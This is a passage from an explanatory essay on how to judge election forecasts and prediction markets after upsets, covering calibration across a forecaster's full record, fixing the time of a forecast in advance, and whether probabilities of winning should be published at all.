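A forecaster can also exploit that protection by answering every miss with "unlikely things happen". Reuters notes that Kalshi and Polymarket have both used this defence, arguing that events with fairly low prices occur often and that political upsets are no different. The remark is true, but it does not show that the forecasts were sound, because a forecaster who invented every number could truthfully say the same.

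The defence that unlikely outcomes sometimes happen is legitimate if the forecaster's whole record supports it. Suppose a forecaster has published 20 independent forecasts of 90 per cent. Even if all the forecasts are right, there is an 88 per cent chance of at least one upset, so the forecaster can fairly ask critics to overlook one. Six or more upsets would have only about a 1 per cent chance, and the defence would not be believable. Critics can check this only if the forecaster has kept every forecast, including those followed by upsets.

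The forecaster must also have fixed the number before the result became known. This is a particular problem for markets because their prices keep moving. *Surprise win by Lula in Brazil not indicative of larger prediction market* (Rybaltowski, 2026) cites betting experts who saw Lula's victory as evidence that odds are fluid and traders can change their minds. Landymore reports that Bolsonaro's price fell from 81 per cent in the morning to as low as 15 per cent as early information arrived. Nearly every market ends up favouring the winner if we wait long enough. To test markets fairly, we have to choose a time beforehand, such as noon on the day before the vote, and use it for every election.

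Forecasts should also be judged by the same standard whether the favourite wins or loses. Landymore points out that admirers had celebrated Polymarket as better than the polls when it favoured Trump in 2024. Anyone who counts the victory of a 60 per cent favourite as proof of skill can't dismiss the defeat of an 80 per cent favourite as bad luck. Silver defended his 2016 forecast by saying that a 30 per cent chance is "a pretty likely occurrence". He had published that number beforehand, as such a defence requires, and his rivals' much lower figures make it more convincing. The forecasters who gave Trump a 1 or 2 per cent chance could offer the same defence, but with far less justification.

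### Whether to publish chances of winning at all

Natalie Jackson, whose forecast for The Huffington Post gave Hillary Clinton a 98 per cent chance of winning, did not use that defence. In a 2020 article for the Center for Politics, she concluded that promoting such forecasts to the general public is "at best a disservice to the audience".

Jackson first argues that nobody knows how uncertain election polls are. The published margin of error covers only the chance variation from sampling people at random. It leaves out errors from failing to reach some people or wrongly guessing who will vote, and past errors may be a poor guide to future ones. Her own model started in early October 2016 by giving Clinton an 84 per cent chance of winning. She refused to include sources of error that she considered subjective, so the main source of uncertainty was the time left before the vote. As the vote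 approached, Clinton's chance rose to 98 per cent, even while some polls showed the race tightening.

Jackson also argues that a model complex enough to handle these errors is too complex for most readers, who see only one simple-looking number. She suspects that most people closed the page when they reached the word "Bayesian". A very confident forecast might also keep some voters at home. Jackson doubts the effect is large, but about 80,000 votes in three states decided the 2016 election.

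Scher makes a similar case in his 2024 article, citing Silver's 2017 warning that readers can misunderstand probabilities. In September 2024, Silver's model alarmed Democrats by giving Trump a 61.3 per cent chance of winning, while most other models gave Harris a chance in the mid-50s. Scher argues that all of them showed a close race that either candidate could win, and that readers would have learned the same thing with less confusion from a poll average with reminders about the margin of error. He adds that simple poll averages have predicted state winners about as well as Silver's models.

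That last comparison uses the 50 per cent rule again, so it can't show what a probability adds. In 2016 both the national poll averages and the models had Clinton ahead, but the averages alone didn't show how safe her lead was. Nate Silver wrote after the 2024 election that a model's real contribution is to show how accurate polls usually are and how their errors in different states are related. Irizarry credits FiveThirtyEight's performance in 2016 partly to its model's allowance for a polling error shared by every state, with a standard deviation that he put at about 2 per cent.

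Reminders about the margin of error are also a weak substitute, since they didn't change people's answers in Westwood and colleagues' experiment. But participants expected landslides when they were shown a probability of winning, which supports Jackson's worry about misreading.

Jackson's point about unmeasured error is harder to answer. In 2016, forecasts of Trump's chance of winning ranged from under 1 per cent to almost 30 per cent, and readers had no simple way to tell which model had handled the polls' errors properly. Jackson tried to avoid subjective choices and still got this badly wrong, giving Clinton a 98 per cent chance. Andrew Gelman, who worked on The Economist's 2020 forecast, accepts that every method involves arbitrary choices.

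Forecasters can at least show how much those choices matter. When critics called The Economist's model overconfident in 2020, Gelman and Elliott Morris added uncertainty to it, and Biden's chance moved by only about three percentage points, to 88 per cent. Morris explained that a much lower figure would require assuming extremely large polling errors. Readers who know this can judge whether such errors are plausible, which they couldn't do from the probability alone.
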